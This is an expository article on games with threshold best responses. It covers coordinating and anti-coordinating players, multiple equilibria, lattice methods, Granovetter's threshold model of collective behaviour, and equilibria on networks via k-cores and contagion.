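# Games with Threshold Best Responses: Multiple Equilibria, Welfare and Best-Response Dynamics

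## What is a threshold best response, and which games produce one?

A threshold best response is a rule for choosing between two actions based on how many other people take one of them. Someone with such a rule takes that action only if enough others do, or only if few enough others do, and the threshold is the number at which their choice changes. People follow roughly this kind of rule when they decide whether to install a messaging app, join a strike, have a child vaccinated or drive into town. Economists, sociologists and engineers study what happens when everyone in a group chooses this way, since each person's choice then depends on everyone else's.

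### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes the result. It can be money or hours saved, but it need not be. In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing what the others choose.

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. When two cars meet on a lane with no markings, each driver's best response is to keep right if the other keeps right, and to keep left if the other keeps left. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. It is a pure Nash equilibrium if every player chooses an action outright instead of at random. The drivers have two pure Nash equilibria, one in which both keep right and one in which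 both keep left. Dastranj (2015), in *Behaviour And Games On Networks*, explains equilibrium in terms of regret, since no player regrets their choice after learning what the others did.

This definition is fairly weak. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, a game can have several, and some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by turning their coin over.

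### One change of sign

Suppose every player has just two actions, 1 and 0, which might be joining and staying out. Suppose also that the others affect a player's payoff only through how many of them take action 1. Call that number m, and write u(1, m) and u(0, m) for the player's payoffs from the two actions. Then

gain from acting = u(1, m) − u(0, m).

The best response is 1 when the gain is positive, 0 when it is negative, and either action when it is zero. In a group of n players, m can be anything from 0 to n − 1, and the best response has a threshold if the gain changes sign at most once as m increases over that range. This is the single-crossing condition. It is easiest to see on the kind of graph that Schelling (1973) drew in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, which plots the payoff from each action against the number of others who choose one of the actions.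 The two payoff curves may cross once or not at all.

Players fall into three types according to whether and how their gain from acting changes sign as more others act. A coordinating player's gain goes from negative to positive, so this player acts when enough others do. An anti-coordinating player's gain goes from positive to negative, so this player acts only when few enough others do. A committed player's gain never changes sign, so this player makes the same choice whatever the others do. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, call these types coordinators, anti-coordinators and stubborn agents. In *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (2019), a stubborn agent is one whose threshold lies beyond anything the others' actions can reach. For example, someone in a group of ten who would join only if twelve others did is committed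 to staying out.

The condition restricts only the sign of the gain, so the gain can fall as m rises. For example, a player whose gain at m = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is −3, −1, −2, 1, 4, 2 has a threshold of three, even though the gain falls twice. Granovetter (1978) makes the same point in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* by plotting a net-benefit curve that rises and falls but crosses zero only once, at 38% participation.

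Some ordinary decisions do not have a threshold best response. Granovetter's counterexample is a stranger in town choosing a restaurant. A nearly empty room is a bad sign and a packed one means an unbearable wait, so the stranger goes in only when the number of diners lies between two limits. Schelling's example is a committee meeting, which is worth attending only if a quorum is likely and attendance won't be comfortably above it. Granovetter warned that when best responses switch twice in this way, his method could no longer guarantee an equilibrium.

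A stronger condition is often easier to check. If the gain from acting never falls as m rises, the actions are strategic complements. If it never rises, they are strategic substitutes. Either condition implies single crossing, because a gain that moves in only one direction cannot cross zero twice. The converse is false, and the six numbers above are a counterexample. In Dastranj's examples, learning a video game is more worthwhile once a friend has learned it (complements), while a second fridge is nearly pointless once a roommate has bought one (substitutes).

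The fridge example is close to a game that *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) calls a best-shot game, in which one person's purchase serves all of that person's neighbours. If using a book is worth 1 and a copy costs 0.3, buying gains a person 0.7 when no neighbour has a copy and loses 0.3 when there is at least one to borrow. The best response is to buy only if no neighbour has, so the choice changes from buying to not buying when m reaches one.

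### The threshold in a payoff matrix

Many models have each player play a two-person game against every neighbour at once, using the same action against all of them. A neighbour is anyone whose choice affects the player's payoff. Four numbers then describe a player's payoffs.

| | Neighbour plays 0 | Neighbour plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays 0** | a | b |
| **Player plays 1** | c | d |

If the player has k neighbours and m of them play 1, action 0 pays a(k − m) + bm in total and action 1 pays c(k − m) + dm. Subtracting,

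gain from acting = (d − b)m − (a − c)(k − m).

Here d − b is what the player gains by playing 1 against a neighbour who also plays 1, and a − c is what the player gives up by playing 1 against a neighbour who plays 0. Setting the gain to zero and solving for the share of neighbours who play 1, m/k, gives the threshold:

q = (a − c) / (a − c + d − b).

Cao and colleagues write the same cut-off as a share of neighbours playing 0, which comes to 1 − q.

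If a − c and d − b are both positive, the player is coordinating and acts when the share is above q. If both are negative, q still lies between 0 and 1, but the player is anti-coordinating and acts when the share is below q. If one is positive and the other negative, the player is committed, because the same action is better against every neighbour. The gain is linear in m, so it crosses zero at most once, and every game of this form therefore has threshold best responses.

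The stag hunt is the usual example. Hunters choose between stag (action 1), which takes cooperation, and hare, which anyone can catch alone. In this example, hare yields 3 whatever the neighbour does, so a = b = 3. Stag yields 4 if the neighbour hunts it too and nothing otherwise, so d = 4 and c = 0. A failed stag hunt then yields 3 less than hare and a successful one yields 1 more, which gives q = 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. A hunter with nine neighbours gets 27 from hare and 4m from stag, where m is the number of neighbours hunting stag. Stag yields 24 if m = 6 and 28 if m = 7, so the hunter needs at least seven of the nine to hunt stag. If the stag is more valuable, with d = 6, q falls to 1/2 and five of the nine are enough.

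Cao and colleagues prove that any game of this kind has an equivalent in which every threshold is one half, so coordinating players follow the majority and anti-coordinating players go against it. The equivalent game adds neighbours who never change their action, and these can have the same effect on a player's behaviour as a higher threshold. For example, suppose the first hunter, who needs seven out of nine neighbours, gains four more who always hunt hare. A bare majority of the thirteen is seven, and all seven must come from the original nine, so the hunter behaves exactly as before.

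The threshold in the stag hunt is a share of the neighbours, while a hired minibus is worth the money once a fixed number of passengers join. If the group grows to eighteen neighbours, the same hunter needs fourteen stag hunters instead of seven, but the minibus still needs the same number of passengers. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024), in *Network Threshold Games*, cover both cases by giving each player a personal threshold and comparing it with a weighted sum of the neighbours' actions, so that a close colleague can count for more than a distant one. They use the name "threshold game" only when players act if enough others do. Anti-coordinating players, who act if few enough others do, also have a cut-off, and *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* (2025) derives both rules from the same kind of payoff, one with "sufficiently large"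 and the other with "sufficiently small".

### More than two actions

When a player has more than two actions, ordered from low to high, the best response can have a threshold for each step up instead of a single cut-off. Suppose each player can put 0, 1 or 2 units of effort into a joint project, and a player who puts in x units gets a payoff of xS − 2.5x², where S is the total effort of the others. The first unit of effort adds S − 2.5 to the payoff, and the second adds S − 7.5. The best response is therefore 0 if S is 2 or less, 1 if S is between 3 and 7, and 2 if S is 8 or more.

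The general name for this is a monotone best response. Jackson and Zenou explain that under strategic complements, the gain from moving to a higher action grows when others move higher, and a player's best response never goes down as others' actions go up. (If several actions tie for best, this holds for both the highest and the lowest of them.) Under strategic substitutes, the best response never goes up as others' actions go up. If effort varies continuously, the best response may change gradually instead of in steps. Langtry and colleagues show that a large class of these continuous games with complements become threshold games when players can choose only full effort or none.

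A threshold best response requires ordered actions. Three languages have no natural order from low to high, so a person who chooses among them by counting speakers has no monotone rule to follow, even though the pull towards what others speak is as strong as with two languages.

### Where the ideas came from

Schelling, an economist at Harvard, began his 1973 paper with a *Newsweek* report that ice hockey players thought it foolish to skate without a helmet but did so because the others did. He treated this as one case of a very wide class, binary choices with externalities, meaning either-or decisions in which one person's choice matters to another. Most of the paper assumes that everybody has the same payoffs. Schelling shifted the payoff curves for the two choices and looked at where they crossed. In one arrangement, the prisoner's dilemma, the same action is best for each person whatever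 the others do, yet everyone would be better off if all did the opposite. He concluded that this arrangement is not particularly special when there are many players.

Granovetter allowed thresholds to differ between people. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must make a decision before that person does, which is the point where the benefits begin to exceed the costs. He took the idea from Schelling's earlier work on residential segregation, where the threshold was for leaving a neighbourhood, and applied it to riots, strikes, migration and walking out of a dull lecture. Replacing each person's table of payoffs with a single number makes large and varied groups easier to analyse. However, as Granovetter acknowledged, one can work out from a list of thresholds who will act, but not whether anybody is better off as a result.

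The terms strategic complements and strategic substitutes come from the study of competing firms. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer studied how a firm's move in one market changes its rivals' behaviour in another. The effect depends on whether more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a larger output, raises or lowers the extra profit its rivals would make from being more aggressive themselves. They called the first case strategic complements and the second strategic substitutes. They found that price competition and output competition can each produce either type, depending on demand.

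In all the work above, "threshold" means a cut-off in what other people do, but in models with private information it often means a cut-off in what a player privately observes. In *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025), for example, each agent decides by comparing its own count of signalling molecules with a fixed number.

### Ten players, two versions

A small example makes the two directions easy to compare. Ten people each decide whether to join something, and staying out always pays 0.

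In the joining version, a player who joins gets m − c, where m is the number of others who join and c is a cost of 4.5. An example is a messaging service where each other member is worth one unit. In the crowding version the signs are reversed and a player who joins gets 4.5 − m, as with a small beach that is worth 4.5 to someone alone there and one unit less for each other bather.

| Others who join (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
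|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, joining version | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Gain, crowding version | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 |

The gain changes sign once in each row, between four and five other players joining. In the joining version, a player joins if at least five others do, so all ten are coordinating players and their actions are strategic complements. In the crowding version, a player joins if at most four others do, so all ten are anti-coordinating players and their actions are strategic substitutes. The half in 4.5 prevents ties.

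The matrix formula gives the same answer. Suppose a player in the joining version who joins earns 0.5 for each other person who joins and loses 0.5 for each who does not, while staying out earns nothing. If m of the nine others join, joining earns 0.5m − 0.5(9 − m) = m − 4.5, and the formula puts the threshold at half of the nine, or 4.5. If the cost c is 7.5 instead, a player needs eight others to join. At c = 9.5 even nine are too few, so everybody is committed to staying out.

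The count m excludes the person choosing. When six of the ten have joined, each member counts five others who have joined, and each outsider counts six.

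## Why does "act if enough others act" allow several equilibria?

Suppose k of the ten people in the joining version have joined. Each member then counts k − 1 others, and each outsider counts k. At a cost of 4.5, members want to stay only if k − 1 is at least 5, and outsiders want to stay out only if k is at most 4. An equilibrium with some people in and some out would need k to be at least 6 and at most 4, which is impossible. Nobody joining is an equilibrium because anyone who joined alone would lose 4.5, and everyone joining is an equilibrium because anyone who left would give up 4.5. These are the only pure Nash equilibria.

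With five members, all ten players want to switch. Each member counts four other members and would gain 0.5 by leaving, while each outsider counts five and would gain 0.5 by joining.

Changing the cost c doesn't make it stable for only some players to join. If a member with k − 1 companions is content, an outsider with the same payoffs would have k companions and so gains by joining. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) gives the general rule that if all players are alike, their actions lie on a single scale and the complementarity is strict, then everybody takes the same action in every equilibrium. Here, nobody joining is an equilibrium if c is at least 0, and everybody joining is an equilibrium if c is at most 9, so any cost from 0 to 9 allows both.

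Everyone joining and nobody joining can both be equilibria of the same game because each person has a reason to join only when enough others do.

### When thresholds differ

Now suppose the ten people need 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 others to join before they do. Each person's cost is 0.5 less than the number of others they need, so the average cost is still 4.5.

If all ten people act at first, each sees nine others acting, so only the person who needs ten stops. The person who needs nine now sees eight others acting and stops too. The remaining eight each see seven others acting, and none of them needs more than seven, so they continue.

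If nobody is in at the start, the person who needs no company joins, then the one who needs one other, then the one who needs two. The remaining seven people each need at least five others and see only three, so the process stops there. Three and eight are the only equilibria. Six is not an equilibrium, for example, because the person who needs six others wants to join.

The same two processes find the extreme equilibria in any game with two actions and finitely many players, as long as no player becomes less willing to act when more of the others act. The set B(S) contains the players who are willing to act when the players in S act, including anyone who is indifferent. If S is a subset of T, then B(S) is a subset of B(T).

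Let S₀ be the set of all players, S₁ = B(S₀), S₂ = B(S₁), and so on. S₁ lies inside S₀ because S₀ contains everybody. It follows that S₂ = B(S₁) lies inside B(S₀) = S₁, that S₃ lies inside S₂, and so on, so nobody who has stopped acting wants to start again. Each round either removes somebody or changes nothing, so with n players the process stops after at most n rounds, at a set S* with B(S*) = S*. Everyone in S* is willing to act and everyone outside prefers not to, so S* is an equilibrium.

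To see that S* is the largest equilibrium, take any other equilibrium E. Its members are willing to act when E acts, so E lies inside B(E). E also lies inside S₀, so B(E) lies inside B(S₀), and hence E lies inside S₁. Repeating the step shows that E lies inside S₂, S₃ and so on down to S*.

Reversing this argument gives the smallest equilibrium. Nobody is active at first, and indifferent players stay inactive. Players who want to act then join until no one else wants to. The set of active players can only grow, and every equilibrium always contains it.

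The proof doesn't rely on counting players, so it also works when some people's actions weigh more than others', when some players are committed, and when players respond only to their neighbours in a network. (If everyone in a network needs k active neighbours, the process that starts from everybody finds the k-core.) However, a single anti-coordinating player breaks the proof, because more action by others can then shrink B(S). A game of coordinating and committed players always has at least one pure equilibrium, but matching pennies, which has one anti-coordinating player, has none.

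### Tarski's theorem and the lattice of equilibria

A general theorem about order underlies this argument. A partial order ranks some pairs and may leave others unranked. For example, when sets are ordered by inclusion, {A, B} is below {A, B, C}, but {A, B} and {C, D} are unranked. A partially ordered set is a complete lattice if every collection of its elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound within the set. For sets of active players, these bounds are the union and the intersection.

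By Tarski's theorem, a function f from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, meaning an x with f(x) = x, if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. The largest fixed point is the least upper bound of all x with f(x) ≥ x, and the smallest is the greatest lower bound of all x with f(x) ≤ x (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990, *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*).

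With two actions, f is the function B, and B(S) ≥ S means that S is self-supporting: everyone in S is willing to act when only the members of S act. The largest equilibrium is the union of all self-supporting groups, so a player who belongs to any of them acts in that equilibrium. The smallest equilibrium is the intersection of all groups that no outsider strictly wants to join.

Topkis brought this reasoning into game theory in 1979. He studied games in which each player chooses from a continuous range, possibly in several dimensions. He proved that pure equilibria exist, including a largest and a smallest, and gave an algorithm for finding these two. Vives and later Zhou proved that the set of equilibria is a complete lattice, so for any two equilibria there is a smallest equilibrium above both and a largest one below both.

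The smallest equilibrium that contains two others can be larger than their union. Suppose A and B each act if the other does, C and D do likewise, and E acts if four others do. Then AB, where only A and B act, is an equilibrium, because C and D are each inactive when the other is, and E needs four others to act. CD is an equilibrium for the same reason. Their union ABCD is not an equilibrium, because four others are now acting and E wants to act too. The smallest equilibrium that contains both pairs is therefore ABCDE.

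The intersection of two equilibria may also fail to be an equilibrium. If E needs only two others to act, ABE and CDE are both equilibria, and E is the only player they share. E won't act alone, so the largest equilibrium contained in both is the one in which nobody acts. The equilibria still form a lattice, but its bounds are not always unions and intersections, because combining two stable groups can lead more players to join, and the players they share may be too few to keep acting.

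### What reasoning alone can rule out

Milgrom and Roberts connected the extremes to what players can work out before they choose. They considered games that meet four conditions:

- Each player's strategies form a complete lattice.
- Each player's payoff has an upper limit and satisfies a continuity requirement.
- If a strategy has several parts, raising one part never makes it less worthwhile to raise another.
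- The gain from a higher strategy never falls when other players choose higher strategies.

When finitely many players have two actions each, the first three conditions hold automatically, and the fourth is the definition of strategic complements.

A strategy is strictly dominated if the player has another that is better whatever the other players do. Players who know that nobody uses dominated strategies can cross them out, look for strategies that have become dominated in the smaller game, and continue. According to Milgrom and Roberts' Theorem 5, each player has a largest and a smallest surviving strategy. It is a pure equilibrium for everyone to play their largest surviving strategy, and also for everyone to play their smallest.

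With two actions, the crossing-out follows the same steps as the two processes described above. The person who needs ten others would not join even if everybody else did, so joining is dominated for them. Once everyone knows this, joining is also dominated for the person who needs nine. From the other end, staying out is dominated first for the person who needs nobody, then for the one who needs one other, then for the one who needs two. So three people must join and two must stay out. Dominance doesn't determine what the middle five will do, because either choice is right for each of them if the other four make it too.

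The two-action version needs only threshold best responses. If acting is a mistake when the largest possible number of others act, it is also a mistake when fewer do, even if the gain from acting rises and falls as that number changes.

The same bounds apply to equilibria in which players randomise or follow a shared random signal, and to any strategy a player could justify by some belief about opponents who reason in the same way. If there is only one pure equilibrium, all of these give the same single prediction. Milgrom and Roberts found such a prediction in models of price competition with several standard kinds of demand. But they warned that the bounds can be too wide to help, because the lowest and highest combinations of strategies may both be equilibria. This happens when all ten people have a cost of 4.5, so iterated dominance rules out nothing.

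### Crossings in a large crowd

In a large population, one person's choice has no noticeable effect on the participation rate, so participants and non-participants see practically the same rate. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x. If a share x takes part in one period, a share F(x) will want to take part in the next, so x is an equilibrium if F(x) = x.

Granovetter graphed this with current participation on the horizontal axis, F(x) on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. Participation grows wherever the curve is above the diagonal, because more people are willing to take part than are doing so, and shrinks wherever the curve is below it. Each crossing is an equilibrium. If the curve crosses from above the diagonal to below it, participation returns to that level after a small disturbance. If it crosses from below to above, the crossing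 is a tipping point, and any disturbance grows.

Granovetter worked through an example in which thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25%. The table gives the percentage of people willing to act for two values of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread.

| Current participation, x (%) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
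| F(x), standard deviation 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 13.6 | 30.9 | 69.1 | 99.4 | 100 |
| F(x), standard deviation 15 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 23.2 | 36.9 | 63.1 | 95.2 | 100 |

With a standard deviation of 10, the curve starts just above the diagonal, drops below it before 1% and rises above it again at a little over 14%. This gives three equilibria, at roughly 1%, 14% and 100%, and the middle one is a tipping point. With a standard deviation of 15, the curve stays above the diagonal until it reaches the top, so the only equilibrium is close to 100%.

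Between these cases, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, the low crossing and the tipping point merge at roughly 6% and then vanish. The final number of rioters in a crowd that starts from zero therefore jumps from about six in a hundred to nearly everybody. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological explanation for such a large effect from so small a change. Only the smallest equilibrium jumps; the one near 100% already existed, but a crowd that started from zero could not reach it.

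There is only one equilibrium when a continuous F is above the diagonal everywhere before the crossing and below it everywhere after. Spreading thresholds out enough to keep the curve's slope below one guarantees this, because an extra percentage point of participation then always attracts less than one further percentage point. For normally distributed thresholds, this takes a standard deviation of about 40 or more. The table shows that this condition isn't necessary, since at a standard deviation of 15 the curve gets much steeper but still crosses only once.

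A single equilibrium also requires some people who would act alone or who would not act even if everyone else did. Without them, F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, so nobody acting and everybody acting are both equilibria, whatever the shape of F in between.

According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling also worked with a smooth distribution at about the same time. He solved for all the levels at which participation could rest, and his main finding was that there may be several. Granovetter instead followed participation up from zero and reported where it stopped.

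### One rioter or a hundred

In Granovetter's example, a hundred people stand in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all hundred are rioting. Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

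In the original crowd, the full riot is the only equilibrium. If k people are rioting and k is less than a hundred, k + 1 people have a threshold of k or less, so at least one person who is not yet rioting wants to join. After the replacement, one person rioting alone is also an equilibrium. The full riot remains an equilibrium because each person sees 99 others rioting and nobody has a threshold above 99. The outcome falls from a hundred rioters to one because the crowd starts with nobody rioting and reaches the new equilibrium first. If everyone were already rioting when the replacement took place, nobody would stop.

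Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state exactly when a crowd of N people goes from zero to full participation. For every whole number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. The altered crowd fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. The condition corresponds to a curve that stays above the diagonal. It is also the condition for full participation to be the only equilibrium.

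Granovetter found the same fragility in crowds drawn at random from a large city with evenly spread thresholds. In 37% of such crowds nobody has a threshold of zero, and in about 14% more exactly one person does and nobody has a threshold of 1. So if nobody is rioting at first, more than half of the crowds end with at most one rioter. Yet the full riot is an equilibrium in all of them, since no one in the city needs more than 99 others to be rioting.

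Macy and Evtushenko's simulations support this reading. In them, people could act slightly before or after their threshold was reached, with an average error rate of 3% in one version, and rioters could stop. Much of the unpredictability Granovetter had found disappeared, because occasional errors carried crowds past gaps in the thresholds where they would otherwise have stalled. A few errors could not have restored the full riot if the replacement had removed it as an equilibrium.

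Either way, one can't infer people's preferences from what a crowd does, as Granovetter argued. But the example is weaker evidence that tiny differences in preferences change what a crowd can sustain. They change what it can reach when no one is acting at first, which matters most for actions, such as riots and strikes, that usually start that way.

### Why mixed equilibria are usually set aside

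The ten people with a cost of 4.5 have one more symmetric equilibrium if they can choose at random. If each tosses a fair coin, each expects 4.5 of the other nine to join, so the expected payoff from joining is 0, the same as from staying out, and nobody can do better than toss the coin. Echenique (2000), in *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities*, proved that when actions lie on a single scale, mixed equilibria like this one lie between the smallest and the largest pure equilibrium.

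They are also hard to sustain. Suppose each person believes that each of the others will join with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. Each now expects 4.59 others to join, so all ten join. After seeing everyone join, nobody has reason to lower their estimate, so all ten join again. If the believed probability falls to 0.49 instead, all ten stay out and continue to stay out.

Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, proved this for any game with strict complements and any equilibrium in which at least two players randomise. If players start from certain beliefs arbitrarily close to the equilibrium beliefs, learning never returns them to the equilibrium. The result assumes that players choose what is best given their current beliefs, without trying to influence later rounds. It also assumes that if a player sees others act at least as much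 as the most she had thought possible, she does not then expect them to act less. Players who forecast from the frequencies of past play meet this second assumption.

Vives and Vravosinos cite this result as their reason for considering only pure equilibria. But the result applies only if the gain from acting rises strictly as more people act, which a threshold best response doesn't require. Also, one can interpret a mixed equilibrium as people making definite choices that look random to others because their payoffs have small private differences. On this interpretation, Echenique and Edlin's proof works only if the error in beliefs is large enough relative to those differences.

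### How much does monotonicity explain?

Everything so far depends on an order in which joining is higher than staying out. The analyst chooses this order, which is not part of the game itself. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001) asked how many games would have complementarities if any order were allowed. He ordered whole strategy profiles, which list every player's choice, instead of ordering each player's actions separately. A game has complementarities in this sense if some order makes the set of profiles a lattice and best responses never go down as the profile goes up.

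For games with finitely many profiles in which every player always has a single best response, his conditions are as follows.

| Pure equilibria | Does a suitable order exist? |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| Exactly one | If and only if simultaneous best responses never go round in a cycle, apart from staying at the equilibrium |
| Two or more | Always |

In the middle case, best responses reach the equilibrium from every starting point because they do not cycle. In infinite games, they can fail to reach it even without cycles. Echenique's exact equivalence concerns orders that rank every pair of profiles.

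Ties further complicate the case of one equilibrium. If each profile has finitely many best responses, the absence of cycles still guarantees an order in which some best response to a higher profile is at least as high as some best response to a lower one. The converse also requires that the equilibrium be the only best response to itself, and that the order rank every pair of profiles and satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity. Two or more equilibria guarantee an order with or without ties. Echenique also showed that, except for special payoffs, a game with two players and two actions each either has no pure equilibrium or has complementarities.

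When a game has two or more equilibria, we can put one at the bottom of the order and another at the top, with all other profiles between them and unranked against each other. Every comparison then involves the bottom or the top. Both are best responses to themselves, and no profile lies below the bottom or above the top, so moving up the order cannot lower the best response.

This works even for the crowding version, where people join only if few others do. Any five people joining is an equilibrium, because each member counts four others and each outsider counts five. If the order places the profile in which the first five join at the bottom and the one in which the other five join at the top, the game has complementarities in Echenique's sense. We can construct such an order from any two equilibria, so its existence can't explain why a game has several.

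Echenique concluded that complementarities have little predictive power by themselves. With his order, the lowest and highest equilibria are the bottom and top of the whole set of profiles, so these bounds exclude nothing. In some games, no other order does better. For example, suppose two drivers choose between left and right. If they choose different sides, both will switch, and then both will switch back. Because of this cycle, no order can put a mismatched profile at the top or bottom, so the two equilibria must be there.

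Requiring a natural order, chosen before anyone solves the game, is much more restrictive. Vives and Vravosinos point out that many games have no complementarities if the order is part of their description, and that an order built from known equilibria is not very useful in practice. The crowding version fails this stricter test. Reversing one player's scale turns substitutes into complements when there are only two players. With ten players, at least two must have scales that run in the same direction, and their actions remain substitutes.

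If we order each person's actions so that joining is higher than staying out, monotone best responses guarantee that an equilibrium exists and give a way to find the smallest and largest equilibria, but they don't guarantee that there are several. For example, the only equilibrium at a cost above 9 is for nobody to join, and the only one in Granovetter's original crowd is the full riot. Several equilibria arise when participation encourages further participation strongly enough that the best-response process stops in different places depending on whether it starts with nobody or everybody joining.

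An order fixed in advance also allows predictions about how equilibria change. Milgrom and Roberts proved that if a change makes higher strategies no less attractive to any player, neither the smallest nor the largest equilibrium can fall. Echenique showed that a free choice of order cannot reproduce every such prediction. Among the ten people with different thresholds, suppose one of those who needed five others now needs only three. The smallest equilibrium rises from three members to four, and the largest remains at eight. If a second person's requirement then falls from five to four, that person joins as the fifth member, and the people who need five, six and seven others follow in turn. The smallest equilibrium then also has eight members, so the group has only one equilibrium.

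## How does a network shape the equilibria, and how many can there be?

People in a crowd all respond to the same turnout, but many decisions depend on what a few friends or colleagues do. Suppose the ten people in the joining version now care only about their own friends. The payoff from joining is the number of friends who join minus 1.5, so each person joins if at least two friends do. In the drawing, letters are people and lines are friendships.

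```
A---B               G
|\ /|              / \
| X |             /   \
|/ \|            /     \
C---D-----E-----F-------H-----I-----J
```

A, B, C and D are all friends with one another (the X is only where two lines cross), and so are F, G and H. E links the two groups, and I and J are attached at the end.

The k-core of a network is the largest group in which everyone has at least k friends in the group. You can find it by removing everyone with fewer than k friends, recounting, and repeating until everyone left has at least k. For k = 2, J has only one friend and is removed first. I then has only H left and is removed next. The other eight each have at least two friends among themselves, so they are the 2-core. For k = 3, the first round removes E, G, I and J. F and H then have only each other, so the second round removes them and leaves A, B, C and D as the 3-core. The 4-core is empty,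 because D is the only person with four friends.

Suppose each player's best response is to be active exactly when at least k friends are active. If everyone starts active, the best-response process repeatedly removes players with fewer than k active friends. This peeling leaves the k-core of the network, and Gagnon and Goyal proved in 2017 that the k-core is the set of active players in the largest equilibrium.

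Two people with the same number of friends can differ in whether they can be active. A and F have three friends each, but if everyone needs three active friends to be active, A is active in the largest equilibrium and F is not active in any. Langtry and colleagues measure a person's position by the highest k for which they belong to the k-core, which is 3 for A and 2 for F.

When everyone needs two friends to join, the network in the drawing has four equilibria: nobody joins, A to D join, F to H join, or A to H join. If A to D and F to H all join, E joins too, because two of E's friends have joined. In the second and third equilibria, one group of friends joins and the other stays out even though all ten people have the same threshold, which could not happen when everyone watched everyone else.

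### Unequal thresholds and weak links

Peeling by a common k no longer works if people need different numbers of friends. Langtry and colleagues therefore divide the weight of each player's links by the total weight that player needs, so that everyone needs a total of 1. Someone who needs four friends counts each as a quarter, and someone who needs two counts each as a half. For players who would act even if nobody else did, the method adds an imaginary player who always acts and whose link to them is enough by itself. The largest equilibrium is then the 1-core of the rescaled network, the set of players left after repeatedly removing anyone whose links to the others still in the set total less than 1.

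Peeling with the two actions swapped gives the smallest equilibrium. Suppose a player's links have total weight d, and the player acts when its links to neighbors who act have weight at least k. The player then stays out when its links to neighbors who stay out have weight at least d − k (at equality, either action is a best response). Peeling therefore finds the largest group that can stay out, and everyone else acts in the smallest equilibrium.

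For example, suppose A and B in the drawing would join whatever their friends did, while the others still need two friends to join. We start with everybody in the group that stays out, then remove A and B. C has three friends and stays out only if at least two of them do, but now only D does. D has four friends and stays out only if at least three of them do, but now only C and E do. We therefore remove C and D too. E stays out because it needs only one friend who does, and F does. Nobody else wants to switch, so in the smallest equilibrium A, B, C and D join.

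For the equilibria in between, Langtry and colleagues give a test that applies when nobody is exactly indifferent. A group is an equilibrium if every member survives peeling in the network of just the group and the links within it, and if no outsider would survive when added to that network alone. Testing one group is quick, but there may be a great many groups to test.

Small changes to a network can have large effects. In an example from the same paper, cutting the weight of one link from 2 to 1 leaves the largest equilibrium unchanged, but cutting it further to 0.98 makes three players stop. One of them no longer has enough support, and the other two depended on that player directly or indirectly. In the drawing, when everyone needs two friends, the effect depends on which link is lost. If F and G are no longer friends, G stops, then H, F and E, and the largest equilibrium shrinks from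 eight people to four, but nobody stops if A and B are the ones who are no longer friends.

This differs from models in which people choose how much effort to make. In the standard one, by Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), a shock to one player slightly changes the effort of everyone connected to them, and the effect fades with distance. With only two actions, a change either passes to the next player at full strength or stops. The most important player can also differ. In a slightly altered version of their example, Langtry and colleagues find two players whose removal would leave just one person active in the largest equilibrium, whereas with continuous effort, removing a third player would reduce total effort most.

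### Cohesive groups and the spread of an action

Morris's *Contagion* (2000) studies thresholds that are a share of a player's neighbours. A group is q-cohesive if at least a share q of each member's neighbours are also in the group. If every player acts when at least a share q of their neighbours do, a q-cohesive group can keep acting even if no one outside it does.

Cohesion can also stop an action from spreading into a group. Suppose each member has more than a fraction 1 − q of their friends inside the group. Then less than a fraction q are outside, so even if everyone outside acts, nobody inside will start.

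Suppose A, B, C and D have installed an app and will keep it, and everyone else installs it once 40% of their friends have. E installs it because one of E's two friends has it. F doesn't, because E is the only one of F's three friends who has it, so the app spreads no further. F, G and H form a triangle that keeps the app out because each has more than 60% of their friends inside it. The share is two-thirds for F and H and 100% for G. If the threshold were 30%, F would install the app, followed by G and H, then I, then J.

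Only a cohesive group can stop an action from spreading to everyone. If the spread stops before reaching everyone, each person without the app has less than a share q of their friends among those with it, and so more than 1 − q among the others without it. The people without it therefore form a blocking group. So an action spreads from a permanent starting group to everyone if and only if no group among the rest is cohesive enough to block it.

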